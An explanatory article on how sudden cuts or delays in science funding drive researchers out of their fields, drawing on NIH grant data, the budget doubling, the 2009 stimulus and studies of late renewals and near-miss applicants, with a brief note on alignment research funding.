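# Countercyclical Science Funding and the Protection of Research Capacity When Money Suddenly Stops

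## What is research capacity, and how does a sudden loss of money damage it?

Research capacity is the trained people, teams, shared know-how, data and equipment that a scientific field needs to produce results. Most of it costs money every month. A funding shock is a large, unexpected reduction, delay or cancellation of that money. A legislature may cut a budget, an agency may pay late, or a donor may lose a fortune. Equipment and data usually survive a few months without funding, but people have rent to pay, so they look for other work, and some leave the field, the country or research altogether. This loss of people, called attrition, is why the damage from a shock can outlast the shortage of money.

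*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how the Nazi dismissal of scientists and the bombing of the Second World War affected German science. Losing 10% of scientists cut output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread in output), and the reduction persisted in the long run. A 10% loss of physical capital cut output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the reduction did not last. The ratio may not carry over to modern budget cuts, because persecution is not a budget cut and many fields now rely on far more expensive machines than they did in the 1930s. Losing scientists probably still does more damage than losing equipment.

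Alignment research is one field where this question matters. It aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Some alignment researchers work at companies that build AI systems, while others work in nonprofit organisations, universities and government institutes, so their salaries come from different sources. Much of the evidence on funding shocks comes from American biomedicine, where economists can use public grant records to trace money to the people it pays. Alignment research is younger and has different funders, so whether that evidence applies to it has to be argued case by case.

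### Who pays, and who lives on the money

The US federal government supplied $53 billion of the $102 billion that American universities spent on research and development in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026). Much of this money comes as project grants. A project grant goes to a principal investigator, the scientist who runs the lab, and pays for a specific piece of work over a fixed number of years.

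The standard example is the R01, the largest grant programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research. An R01 usually lasts four or five years, after which the investigator must compete to renew it. According to *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024), investigators usually start to apply about a year before the money ends, but only about 20% of renewal applications succeed in a given year. Even an application that succeeds at the first attempt typically takes 8 to 20 months to turn into funds. Results can also vary widely from year to year even if the lab itself doesn't change. One researcher quoted in the Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* applied for ten R01s in one year and won none, then won three in a row the next year with revised applications.

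An investigator's grant also supports other people, including graduate students and postdocs (researchers who have a doctorate and hold a temporary training post). Some have federal fellowships of their own, but far more are paid from a larger federal award to a university. According to GAO's *STEM*, a 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress, these larger awards paid 81% of the postdocs and 69% of the full-time graduate researchers whom the government supported in 2021. NCSES's *Primary source of support for postdoctoral appointees in science, engineering, and health*, a table from the government's statistics office for science, shows that federal money was the main support of 48.1% of all US postdocs in those fields in 2024, and universities' own funds were the main support of another 25.2%. In computer science, the federal share was 39.4%.

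Soft money is salary that comes from time-limited grants instead of a permanent budget. *Understanding faculty salaries*, a guide from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, explains that postdocs typically work on one-year renewable agreements that depend on the availability of funds. When the grant ends, the position may end too. Some entire institutes run on soft money. Brady West, who works at one at the University of Michigan, says in Cobb County Courier's *A Michigan research professor explains how NIH funding works* that faculty, staff and graduate students there all have to raise the money for their own salaries. Stanford School of Medicine's *Funding* sets new faculty members a target of 80% of salary and benefits from outside sources.

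The Association of American Medical Colleges reported in *Sponsored Program Salary Support to Medical School Faculty in 2009* (2011) that grants covered 29% of the salaries of research faculty with medical degrees and 49% for those without. The figures are old and cover only full-time faculty, who are the best protected people in a lab.

Tham and colleagues identified about 4,200 people on the payroll of some 600 labs that each depended on a single R01 grant. Faculty made up 21% of them, postdocs and graduate students 31%, and technicians, staff scientists, undergraduates and other employees the remaining 48%. One year before its grant expired, the median lab spent $13,900 a month on pay and $900 on suppliers, so an investigator who has to save money has little to cut except people. Universities can often move a graduate student to a teaching post, but technicians and postdocs seldom have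 that option. One investigator expected support staff who do not write papers to go first, though they may be the ones who keep the work running. Lyumkis and Dixon write in *Science Can't Wait* that many labs at their institution, the Salk Institute, rely on long-term staff, often with doctorates, who may lose their jobs when a grant is late.

### Leaving takes weeks, training takes years

Staff can start leaving before the money runs out. One investigator told Tham and colleagues that a union contract required the university to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not yet secure, and such a warning gives people good reason to look for other jobs. Another investigator's technician had already moved to a new job when the lab's grant came through. Such losses can lead to further losses. A third investigator compared running a lab to surfing, saying that a lab that falls behind the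 wave has no people, and without people it has no data. A lab without new data has little to put in its next grant application.

Training replacements takes years. According to NCSES's *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, scientists and engineers who finished in 2024 took a median of 5.6 years from starting the doctoral programme and 6.8 years from starting graduate school. For computer science the figures were 5.6 and 7.0. Many then spend more years as postdocs before they lead their own research.

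A simple stock-and-flow model, which tracks how many people are in a field and how many enter and leave, makes the consequence visible. The numbers are an illustration and describe no real field. A field has 100 researchers, and in ordinary years arrivals balance departures. Its money stops for one year and 30 people leave. When the money returns, 10 of them come back, so the field has 80. Training then adds 5 people a year beyond normal replacement. If *L* is the number who leave, *R* the number who return and *g* the extra people whom training adds each year, the time the field needs to regain its size is

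(*L* − *R*) / *g* = (30 − 10) / 5 = 4 years.

The one-year stop leaves the field short of researchers for four more years. If each year's recruits arrive at the end of the year, the field is 20 researchers short in the first year after the money returns, then 15, 10 and 5. The total loss is 50 researcher-years of work, plus any work lost during the stopped year itself.

Experience takes longer to rebuild. Suppose researchers average ten years of it, so the full field holds 1,000 researcher-years. Suppose also that the people who left and returned had average experience, that normal replacement keeps the original 80 at that average, and that the 20 extra recruits start with none and all stay.

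| Time | Researchers | Experience (researcher-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the stop | 100 | 1,000 |
| When the money returns | 80 | 800 |
| 2 years later | 90 | 805 |
| 4 years later | 100 | 830 |
| 8 years later | 100 | 910 |
| 12 years later | 100 | 990 |

The field's headcount recovers in year four, but its stock of experience takes twelve and a half years to return to its old level. The result depends on who leaves. If mostly junior researchers leave, the field keeps more of its experience at first but later lacks a generation of leaders.

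In this example, the field recovers much faster if fewer people leave. If 15 people had left instead of 30, and 5 had returned, the field would have been back to its original size in two years. The assumption about training is optimistic, because universities that admit more doctoral students on the day the money returns must wait more than five years for the first of them to graduate. A field that relied on those students alone, at five a year, would need between eight and nine years to recover.

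A field could recover faster by hiring from neighbouring fields, probably at higher pay, but this has a limit. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) shows that a significant fraction of any increase in US government research spending went into higher wages for existing scientists, because most research spending is salary and the supply of scientists responds little to pay. The finding concerns ordinary budget growth in the last century, but it gives some reason to doubt that doubling the budget next year would make up for having no budget this year.

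### Stopped work, lost people, missing newcomers

A sudden loss of money can stop work, remove people and deter newcomers. These effects need to be described separately because recovery from each takes a different amount of time. The disruption of US science funding since early 2025 has produced all three. The Boston Globe (2026) and a polling firm approached nearly 4,000 scientists with NIH grants, and 367 completed the survey. Chemistry World's *US researchers are advising students not to enter academia* reports that these Massachusetts researchers had narrowed the scope of their research, and that most had delayed hiring. One-third had laid off workers, and more than one in six had lost researchers to institutions abroad. Over two-thirds now recommend that their students consider careers outside academia. The response rate was below 10%, and the worst-affected scientists may have been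 the most likely to respond, so the percentages are unreliable estimates for the state as a whole.

Stopped work is the easiest of these losses to repair if the samples, data and staff are still there when the money returns, but the staff are often gone. Grant Witness, which tracks federal grants, estimates that the government terminated, froze or disrupted nearly 5,800 NIH grants from March 2025 on. The Wall Street Journal (2026) reports that court orders and settlements helped restore about 4,550 of them, but universities had already laid off staff and cancelled projects.

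Research capacity can be damaged even if no one cancels a grant. By late May 2026, NIH had made about half as many new awards as it normally does by that date, although Congress had approved the money. In *University Leaders Sound Alarm Over Slow Release of Federal Research Funds*, Agarwal (2026) argues that universities had already let researchers go and admitted fewer students, and could not easily undo those decisions if the funds came later. She writes for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for those funds, but her account of how the damage happens fits what researchers in individual labs describe.

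Fewer people may enter research because they lose interest or because departments admit fewer students. In May 2026, Massachusetts Institute of Technology president Kornbluth described the second cause in *A message from President Kornbluth about funding and the talent pipeline*. Departments unsure of their grants had become cautious about admitting graduate students, and outside a few programmes new enrolment for the coming year was close to 20% below 2024.

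*Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) measured loss of interest in academic careers through a March 2025 survey of 916 doctoral students and postdocs in biomedicine. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier. The response rate was only 8.3%, and people do not always act on their intentions. Entry can also rebound quickly when a funder chooses to increase it. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of non-medical basic science, named a record number of graduate fellows in April 2026 after an unusually small class the year before, according to a news item in UC Irvine's *Fed Update* (2026).

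The prospect of a cut also has effects. Almost 1,000 people in ecology, evolution and marine science responded to the American Society of Naturalists' *2026 July Survey* (2026). They attributed lost jobs and training places both to direct cuts and to uncertainty about possible future cuts.

### When a departure is not a loss

Not every departure damages research capacity. People who change jobs take their knowledge with them, and others benefit from it. *Entrepreneurial Spillovers* treats departing employees as one of the channels by which new knowledge leaves the firm that produced it. Being forced out may also benefit some researchers in bad jobs. Scientific American cites a 2023 report from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on young scientists “trapped” in precarious and poorly paid laboratory jobs. An investigator whom Tham and colleagues interviewed said that good people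 “get picked up by other labs”, in which case the field keeps the researcher even though it loses the team.

These arguments hold for ordinary turnover, but they are weaker for turnover caused by a funding gap, because a gap pushes people out whether or not they would do better elsewhere. Tham and colleagues compared labs whose grants were renewed late with labs whose grants were renewed on time. The two groups were similar beforehand; if anything, the late ones had published more. If the gap had moved people to better jobs, their pay should have risen, but among those who kept working in the United States it fell by 20% relative to colleagues in labs without a gap.

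Pay is an imperfect measure of how useful a job is, and the comparison leaves out everyone who went abroad. A researcher's departure can also be a loss to a field without being a loss to society. A safety researcher who moves to a product team may be happy, well paid and productive there, but the field still has to train a replacement.

### What stands between a missed payment and the payroll

A lab or an organisation may be able to protect its people from a funding shock if it has other money to draw on until new support arrives. Its runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it already holds. A group with $600,000 in the bank and costs of $50,000 a month has a runway of twelve months. Bridge funding is short-term money that supports a person or a team between one source of funding and the next. Universities sometimes provide it, but the investigators interviewed by Tham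 and colleagues expected the sums to be too small to save jobs.

Both kinds of buffer are easier to refill in good times. Procyclical funding rises and falls with the economy or with donors' wealth, so it shrinks when other sources are shrinking too. Countercyclical funding increases during downturns. A lab that loses a grant in a good year can apply to other funders, and its staff can find jobs with colleagues nearby. In a bad year, if most funding is procyclical, the other funders are also cutting back and those colleagues aren't hiring.

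## Does research funding fall in bad times, and can governments offset it?

Most studies find that companies do less research in recessions, although in theory they have a reason to do more. A company that moves engineers from production to research gives up the profit their usual work would have earned, which economists call the opportunity cost of research, and that profit is small when sales are weak. If nothing else mattered, companies would do more research in slumps and have new products ready for the recovery. *Public R&D Investment in Economic Crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2021) reviews several explanations for why they do less, two of which have very different implications for policy.

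### Why companies cut research when it is cheap

One explanation is that companies run out of cash. Lenders find it hard to judge unfinished research, so companies pay for most research from their own income, which shrinks in a recession. Aghion and co-authors (2012) tested this using data on about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. Pellens and colleagues report that, in this sample, firms able to borrow freely invested more in research during slumps, as the opportunity-cost theory predicts, while firms with limited credit invested less. The tighter a firm's credit, the more closely its research spending followed the economy.

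Barlevy (2007) offers a rival explanation that doesn't depend on credit. In his model, an inventor earns high profits only until competitors copy the invention. Those profits are larger in a boom, so companies time both their research and their product launches for booms. Because they ignore the benefit that competitors get from copying, they do this even though society would gain more from research in slumps. If he is right, research should follow the economy most closely in industries where products become obsolete quickly. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014) found this pattern in US data.

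If companies cut research in a recession because they lack cash, loans or grants should revive it. If they are waiting for a boom, a loan will change little, and a government that wants more research in a slump has to pay for it directly. The French results are hard to reconcile with Barlevy's explanation that companies wait for a boom, because firms with good credit should also have waited. But credit alone doesn't easily explain the results on obsolescence, so both mechanisms probably operate.

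Governments have less reason than companies to fear imitation, and most rich countries can borrow in a recession, so they could behave like the French firms with good credit. But recessions also reduce tax revenue and raise spending on unemployment, and research is easy to postpone.

### What governments have done in recessions

*Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the same study, covers 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019. It uses two measures of public research and development (R&D): budget appropriations, which show what a government planned to spend, and government-financed R&D, which comes from surveys of the organisations that do the research and shows what they actually spent.

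The test relates this spending to growth in gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total output. In simplified form, the equation for each country in year *t* is

*y*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × GDP growth(*t*) + *c* × *y*(*t* − 1) + other factors

where *y* is either the logarithm of public R&D or its growth rate. If *b* is positive, public R&D is procyclical. If *b* is negative it is countercyclical, and if *b* is zero it is acyclical, meaning that it doesn't respond to the economy. The equation includes the previous year's R&D because budgets change slowly. The other factors include the size of the economy and the government's surplus, debt and interest rate in the previous year.

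Public R&D was procyclical over the whole period. An extra percentage point of GDP growth was associated with 0.45% more government-financed R&D and 0.34% more in appropriations. This pattern came from funding for universities and government laboratories, while public funding for research inside companies showed no clear relation to the economy.

On average, if GDP growth fell by five percentage points, the growth of government-financed R&D would fall by about two. That would strain a research system, but it is much smaller than the funding shocks that empty laboratories. Countries differed greatly, however. After 2008, Spain and Greece cut their research budgets severely, while Germany expanded its programmes.

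Pellens and colleagues then separated recessions, defined as years when GDP shrank, from other years. They also grouped countries by rank in the 2020 Global Innovation Index. The nine leaders were Switzerland, Sweden, the United States, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Germany and South Korea. The table shows the change in the growth of government-financed R&D, in percentage points, for each extra percentage point of GDP growth. An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.

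| Countries | Outside recessions | In recessions |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 0.49* | 0.28 |
| Leading innovators (9) | 0.25 | −0.48* |
| Innovation followers (9) | 0.29* | 0.86 |
| Moderate innovators (11) | 0.86* | 0.36 |

In the leading countries, the deeper the recession, the faster public R&D grew. This may be partly deliberate stimulus and partly automatic, because public universities and institutes cannot easily dismiss permanent staff and so keep paying their salaries. That protection is weaker where researchers' salaries depend on temporary grants.

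Pellens and colleagues conclude that public R&D becomes acyclical in recessions on average, but the evidence is thin. The estimate of 0.28 has a standard error of 0.41, so the data are compatible with sizeable cuts as well as with increases. The result for the leaders is firmer, although it rests on nine countries and few recessions. The 2021 version, which grouped countries differently, found countercyclical spending among followers as well as leaders, and procyclical spending among moderate innovators. Only the finding about leaders held in the published version. The ranking also dates from the end of the period, so some countries may rank highly because they protected research in earlier slumps.

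Cuts can also come after a recession has ended. In the published estimates, when a government's budget balance was worse by 1% of GDP, growth in government-financed R&D was about 0.4 percentage points lower the following year. According to earlier work cited with those estimates, most EU countries maintained or raised research spending from 2008 to 2010, but some then struggled to keep it up. A laboratory that gets through a recession may therefore still face a cut when its government starts to reduce the deficit.

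### The doubling of the NIH budget

Two American expansions show what happens when governments increase research budgets suddenly. One was the doubling of the NIH budget, which Congress planned as an investment in medicine rather than a remedy for a recession, but its aftermath is well documented. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, studied it as a warning for other sciences. Annual spending rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Advocates had wanted to spread the increase over ten years, but the government did it in five. Adjusted for consumer prices, spending rose 76%, compared with 40% over the whole previous decade.

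Then growth almost stopped. The budget rose by 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and not at all in 2006 or 2007. After inflation, it was 6.6% smaller in 2007 than in 2004. The budget kept most of the increase from the doubling, yet researchers found it much harder to win a grant than before the doubling began. Figures from NIH (2012) for research project grants, its main type of award, show how this happened.

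| Year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 24,151 | 7,518 | 31% |
| 2003 | 34,710 | 10,393 | 30% |
| 2006 | 45,688 | 9,128 | 20% |
| 2009 | 43,140 | 8,881 | 21% |
| 2010 | 45,983 | 9,455 | 21% |
| 2011 | 49,592 | 8,765 | 18% |
| 2012 | 51,313 | 9,032 | 18% |

The success rate did not improve even while funding was growing, because applications grew as fast as awards. After 2003, awards fell by 12% and applications rose by another 32%. Most of the resulting fall in the success rate came from the increase in applications. If applications had stayed at their 2003 level, the rate in 2006 would have been 26% instead of 20%.

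Freeman and Van Reenen explain why a shortage of grants can increase applications. A scientist who is confident of winning submits one proposal, but when the odds worsen, they submit two or three to keep the lab open. The extra proposals lower everyone's odds and leave less time for research and for reviewing other people's proposals. The share of new grants awarded on first submission fell from 51% in 2003 to 28% in 2007. A rejected applicant who revised and resubmitted could lose about a year.

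Awards fell because NIH had already promised much of its budget. A grant made in 2003 still needs money in 2004, 2005 and 2006. According to NIH figures, annual spending on research project grants rose by about $1.03 billion between 2003 and 2006, while the cost of grants already running rose by $1.02 billion. Spending on new and renewed grants fell by about $160 million.

The doubling also brought in people who later could not find independent posts. The number of postdocs in US biomedical labs grew rapidly, many of them from abroad, while the number of principal investigators barely changed. Freeman and Van Reenen point out that permanent jobs were already scarce before the doubling, and that the number of postdocs had grown faster than the number of tenured faculty since the 1980s. But the slowdown most hurt those who had trained or started their first labs during the boom. Labs came under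 pressure to cut staff, and the number of principal investigators at NIH's own laboratories fell by 9%.

They describe the problem with a standard investment model. If *K* is the number of working scientists, *I* the number who enter each year and *δ* the share who leave, then

*K*(*t*) = *I*(*t*) + (1 − *δ*) × *K*(*t* − 1).

An example with invented numbers shows why the speed of growth matters. A field has 1,000 scientists, 5% of whom leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If it grows to 1,200 by adding 100 scientists a year for two years, it must take in 150 people and then 155. After that it needs only 60 a year, so openings fall by more than 60% even though the field isn't shrinking. If it instead grows by 20 a year for ten years, intake rises from 70 to 79 and then falls to 60, a drop of about a quarter. Rapid growth is also more disruptive, because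 setting up five labs at once probably causes more than five times the disruption of setting up one.

It is unclear how much more science the doubling of NIH's budget produced. The number of biomedical papers from US labs grew at a steady rate after 1999, and the American share of papers in biology and medicine did not rise. But no one knows what would have happened without the money, and paper counts don't measure quality. Freeman and Van Reenen conclude only that NIH probably got less science than it would have from a more even increase.

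Some of the money may have gone into higher pay, the effect that Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* found for US research spending generally. The size of the effect depends on how many more people will do research when pay rises. If a 1% rise in pay brings in *e*% more researchers, the share of a small increase in the wage bill that goes into higher pay is

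1 / (1 + *e*).

If the number of researchers is fixed, *e* is zero and all of the increase goes into pay. If *e* is 1, half of the increase goes into pay. The supply of researchers responds more over time, as higher pay attracts students, and Freeman and Van Reenen add that recruitment from abroad makes it respond faster than it once did. Money that replaces a lost salary should push up pay less, because it keeps an existing researcher rather than adding to the demand for new ones.

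### The 2009 stimulus

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, passed in response to a recession, provided $18.4 billion for basic research across federal agencies, according to Physics Today's *Academic research, DOE facilities are buoyed by recovery act* (2010). NIH received $10.4 billion, equal to about a third of its annual budget. GAO's *National Institutes of Health* (2011) reports that the agency had to commit the money in fiscal years 2009 and 2010, though researchers could keep spending it afterwards.

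NIH moved quickly by funding 4,497 applications that reviewers had already assessed but the ordinary budget could not cover, and by making more than 8,000 additional payments to existing grants. It also invited new proposals. In its summary of the programme, NIH reports that it received more than 20,000 applications for its Challenge Grants and funded 892, fewer than one in twenty.

The money did protect jobs. NIH estimated that it created or preserved about 50,000, including some 5,000 summer positions. GAO counted the equivalent of 11,925 full-time jobs in the last quarter of 2009 and 22,878 in the quarter that ended in September 2010. Each figure covers a single quarter, so adding them would count the same people more than once. GAO also questioned 50 principal investigators with large grants, who were not a representative sample. About half said the money had let them avoid cutting jobs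 or hours. New hires held 29% of the jobs the money supported in their labs, and existing employees held 54%.

The stimulus was less successful at keeping whole labs running. Sorin and Hannum (2014), in *Which extramural scientists were funded by the US National Institutes of Health*, traced the money to about 13,000 principal investigators. It created or preserved the posts of only about 3,000, while the other 10,000 received additional funding. The stimulus still created principal investigators more efficiently than the comparable period of the doubling of the NIH budget, but the effect did not last.

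When the stimulus ended, the success rate for ordinary NIH grants fell from 21% in 2010 to 18% in 2011. (These rates appear to exclude awards funded by the stimulus.) The ordinary budget had shrunk by less than 1%, but applications had risen by 8%. Akst, in *NIH Funding Hits All-Time Low*, reported that 18% was the lowest rate in the agency's history. Sally Rockey, who ran NIH's grants to outside researchers, wrote in a post republished by Edge for Scholars that the stimulus had raised applications for several years after it ended. Applications did not dip until 2013, the year of the budget sequester. NIH's figures fit her account, since applications for research project grants had fallen from 47,455 in 2007 to 43,140 in 2009 before rising again. But they had also risen steeply between 2003 and 2007, when there was no stimulus, so other causes may have contributed.

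### Stabilising a budget or adding a surge

The same extra sum can prevent a drop in new grants or cause one, depending on what is happening to the ordinary budget. Suppose an agency has an annual budget of 100 units and awards four-year grants that each cost one unit a year. In a normal year it pays for 75 grants that are already running and starts 25 new ones. The table shows how many grants it starts under different changes to its funding in year 1, after which the budget returns to 100.

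| Year | Cut to 80, nothing added | Cut to 80, 20 added | Full budget, 20 added | Full budget, 20 added and paid in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 45 | 25 |

If the 20 units replace money that the agency has lost, it can still award 25 new grants a year. If the agency has a full budget and uses the 20 units to start 20 more grants, those grants will cost another 20 units the following year, when the extra money is gone. New awards then fall from 45 to 5, and this surge and drop repeat whenever the large group of grants expires. The agency can avoid this by using the 20 units for five extra grants and paying for all four years at once, a practice called forward funding.

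Real agencies can soften these swings. NIH trimmed continuing grants by 2.35% in 2006 to pay for more new ones. The stimulus money was short-lived, which limited the commitments it left behind, but the people and proposals it had attracted remained. A temporary surge therefore does less harm if it keeps existing teams employed or buys things that need no further support, such as equipment, than if it increases the number of people who will need grants later.

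Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that governments choose a long-term ratio of R&D to GDP and approach it gradually. Funding set at a fixed share of each year's GDP would fall in a recession, so a countercyclical version would have to follow the long-term trend of output. They also propose adding a small payment to every research grant, which universities would have to save and use to support researchers when funding levels off. They acknowledge that the results of such a scheme are hard to predict. The scheme would require saving in good years, but Pellens and colleagues found that most governments let research spending rise with the economy.

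## What happens to researchers when their own grant lapses?

When one lab's grant is late, similar labs nearby continue as usual, so the effect of the missing money is easier to isolate than in a national budget cut. The most detailed evidence comes from a Census Bureau working paper by Tham and colleagues, who used US tax records to track the staff of NIH-funded labs.

### Why renewals arrive late

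An R01 project can run for several terms if its investigator wins each renewal. Often the new money starts as soon as the old money stops. In other cases NIH approves the renewal but the lab has to wait weeks or months for the funds.

*Science, interrupted* (Tham 2023), an earlier study by the working paper's lead author, traces these gaps to late budgets and staggered application reviews. Congress has seldom passed a budget by 1 October, when the fiscal year begins, so NIH usually starts the year on a continuing resolution, a law that provides temporary money. NIH keeps paying existing grants, at a reduced rate at first, but may hold back renewals until it knows how much it can spend. Applications also come in three review rounds a year, and NIH may keep a good one waiting in case a later round brings better ones. A shutdown can make the delays worse, as in fiscal year 1996, when one slowed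 the paperwork and led NIH to postpone review meetings.

Investigators can also cause delays, for example by applying late or having to revise a rejected application. But two equally good labs may still fare differently because one's grant happened to expire during a budget dispute in Congress, and the study relies on this element of luck.

### From the payroll to the tax return

Tham and colleagues used UMETRICS, a database of payments that universities make from research grants. Its records show whom each grant paid and what kind of job the person held. The study covered 33 universities, which represent about a third of US federal research spending. Tham and colleagues linked the people in these records to tax records, which show whether someone earned money in the United States and how much. They looked for people without US earnings in the 2020 census to see whether they had left the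 country. They also checked who was still publishing.

The main comparison covers labs with a single R01, all of which eventually received their renewal money. It compares interrupted labs, which waited more than 30 days for the money to start, with labs whose money started within 30 days.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Let *I* be the share of people from interrupted labs who have no US earnings, and *C* the same share for labs paid on time. With 1 for the period before the grant expired and 2 for the period after it, the estimated effect of the gap is

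(*I*₂ − *I*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁).

The second bracket is needed because many people leave labs anyway. Students graduate, postdocs finish their training and some foreign researchers go home. In labs paid on time, the share of people without US earnings rose from 4.2% to 12.3%. Subtracting that increase of 8.1 percentage points leaves the effect of the funding gap, provided the interrupted labs would otherwise have seen the same increase.

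### What a gap of more than 30 days does

A funding gap raised the share of people not working in the United States by 3 percentage points. Tham and colleagues call this a 40% increase because they compare it with the 8.1-point rise in labs that NIH paid on time. If both groups started from the same level, about 15% of people in labs with a gap later had no US earnings, compared with about 12% in the other labs. Most people therefore kept working in the United States, and most of those who stopped would have done so even without a gap.

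Even so, the extra departures seem to be lasting. About half of the people the gap pushed out of US employment appear to have left the country permanently. In a lab system of 1,000 people, that would mean about 30 more people without US earnings, about 15 of them abroad. The census can miss people who still live in the country, so the number abroad is less certain than the total. The people who appear to have left were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Most should have kept publishing if they had moved to similar labs in other countries, so many of them seem to have left research altogether.

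Postdocs and graduate students were hit hardest. Their departures from the United States rose the most, and their publishing fell more than that of others. The 20% loss of pay among people who kept working in the United States was also concentrated among trainees and other non-faculty employees, such as technicians and undergraduates. A study that followed only investigators would miss much of this damage.

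In slides from July 2024, Tham and colleagues compare this three-percentage-point effect with other influences on careers. It is a third of the effect of motherhood on nonemployment among people with biology doctorates, and similar to the effect of green card delays on whether foreign doctoral graduates stay in the United States. Funding delays account for about 5% of all US nonemployment among the research staff in their data, which is a lot for an administrative delay to money that NIH did eventually pay.

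Grants often end for good, which is harder on a lab than a late renewal. Haggerty and Fenton (2018), in *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*, followed 1,496 scientists who won their first R01 or an equivalent grant from NIH's allergy and infectious disease institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 43% had not won another. The comparison of late and prompt renewals leaves out the labs of that 43%, so it probably understates the effect on staff when a grant lapses and nothing replaces it.

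### Are late labs weaker labs?

NIH does not choose at random which labs have to wait. If it first pays the applications it likes best, the labs that wait may be weaker, and their staff might have left even if the money had arrived on time.

Several facts count against this explanation. All of the labs won their renewals in a competition that most applicants lose, so the comparison leaves out the weakest. The method compares changes over time, so any fixed difference in quality between the groups cancels out. Quality would distort the result only if the late labs were already getting worse, and Tham's earlier study found no sign of that. The late labs that Tham and colleagues studied had, if anything, the better publication record.

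Tham and colleagues found that gaps of more than 90 days did not have stronger effects than shorter gaps, and the estimated rise in departures was larger after the shorter ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that missing money drives people out, because a gap of six months should then do more damage than one of six weeks. It is also hard to reconcile with the theory that weak labs explain the rise in departures, because NIH would presumably keep the weakest labs waiting longest.

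One possible explanation is that people leave before the money runs out, when nobody in the lab knows how long the gap will be or whether the renewal will come at all. A postdoc who accepts another job the month before the grant expires is gone however long the gap turns out to be. Tham and colleagues quote David Cheresh, a cancer researcher at the University of California, San Diego, who says that NIH's uncertainty affects his willingness to hire. Chance may also explain part of the pattern, because splitting the sample by gap length leaves fewer people in each group. If uncertainty causes most of the harm, an early and reliable promise of renewal could prevent some departures even if the payment came late.

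### Applicants who just miss a grant

Other economists and sociologists have studied what happens to scientists who apply for a grant and don't get it. Winners usually have better proposals than losers, so a plain comparison would confuse the effect of the money with the quality of the scientist. To avoid this, researchers use a method called regression discontinuity, which compares only applicants whose review scores fell just above or just below the funding cut-off. A reviewer's mood could have put many of them on the other side, so the two groups should be nearly identical apart from the grant.

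Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) compared scientists who narrowly won an early-career grant with those who narrowly lost. Over the following eight years, the winners received more than twice as much further funding and were more likely to become full professors, according to the summary in *Funding Landscape of Early-Career Scientists* (Raptis, Gasque and colleagues, 2026). Sociologists call this a Matthew effect, in which early success brings later success regardless of merit. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, the difference arose partly because winners had more resources for preparing new applications and partly because losers stopped competing.

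Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, reached a more surprising result with R01 applications from 1990 to 2005. They studied investigators who had first applied to NIH within the previous three years and scored close to the cut-off. Of these, 561 narrowly won funding and 623 narrowly missed it. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and the standing of their institution.

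A year later, the share of near-missers still active in the NIH system, meaning that they applied for or held NIH grants at some later point, was 11.2% lower than the share of winners. In year seven, the difference was still 11.8%. Using the cut-off to estimate the effect, Wang and colleagues found that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the system within ten years. Some of these people may have continued in research with other funders or in industry.

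The near-missers who stayed published about as many papers per person as the winners, but more of their papers were hits, defined as the most cited 5% in their field and year. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were hits, compared with 13.3% for the winners. The advantage continued in the next five years, and clinical trials were also more likely to cite the near-missers' work.

The result seems to suggest that rejection helps the scientists who stay in research, but attrition could also explain it. If the less able or less determined near-missers quit, the average quality of those who remain goes up even if nobody improves.

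Wang and colleagues tested the selection explanation in two ways. They first compared the survivors from both groups on their records before the decision and found no significant difference, although publication records don't measure determination. They then removed winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people. To favor the selection explanation as much as possible, they removed the winners who went on to publish the fewest hits but the most other papers. The near-missers still outperformed the remaining winners.

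A rough calculation points the same way. Suppose that another 12% of the winners had quit, that these people would have published as many papers as everyone else, and that not one of those papers would have been a hit. The winners' hit rate would have risen to

13.3% / (1 − 0.12) = 15.1%,

which is still below the near-missers' 16.1%. Selection could therefore account for a good part of the gap under extreme assumptions, but probably not for all of it.

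Wang and colleagues could not establish what else made the near-missers better. They checked whether the near-missers had changed topic, moved to another institution or found stronger collaborators, but none of these explained the difference. It is plausible that the near-missers worked harder after being rejected, but the data can't show this. The estimates that use the cut-off most strictly are also fragile, with p-values of 0.041 for hit papers and 0.046 for citations, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in the way of young scientists.

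By a rough calculation from these figures, the near-missers as a group wrote about as many hit papers as the winners, despite the departures. The result does not show that a funding shock does no harm, because the study followed investigators and not the people they employed or might have employed. Someone who misses a first grant has often not built a team yet, but an investigator whose established lab loses its grant may come back with a better proposal two years later and find that the technicians and postdocs have gone.

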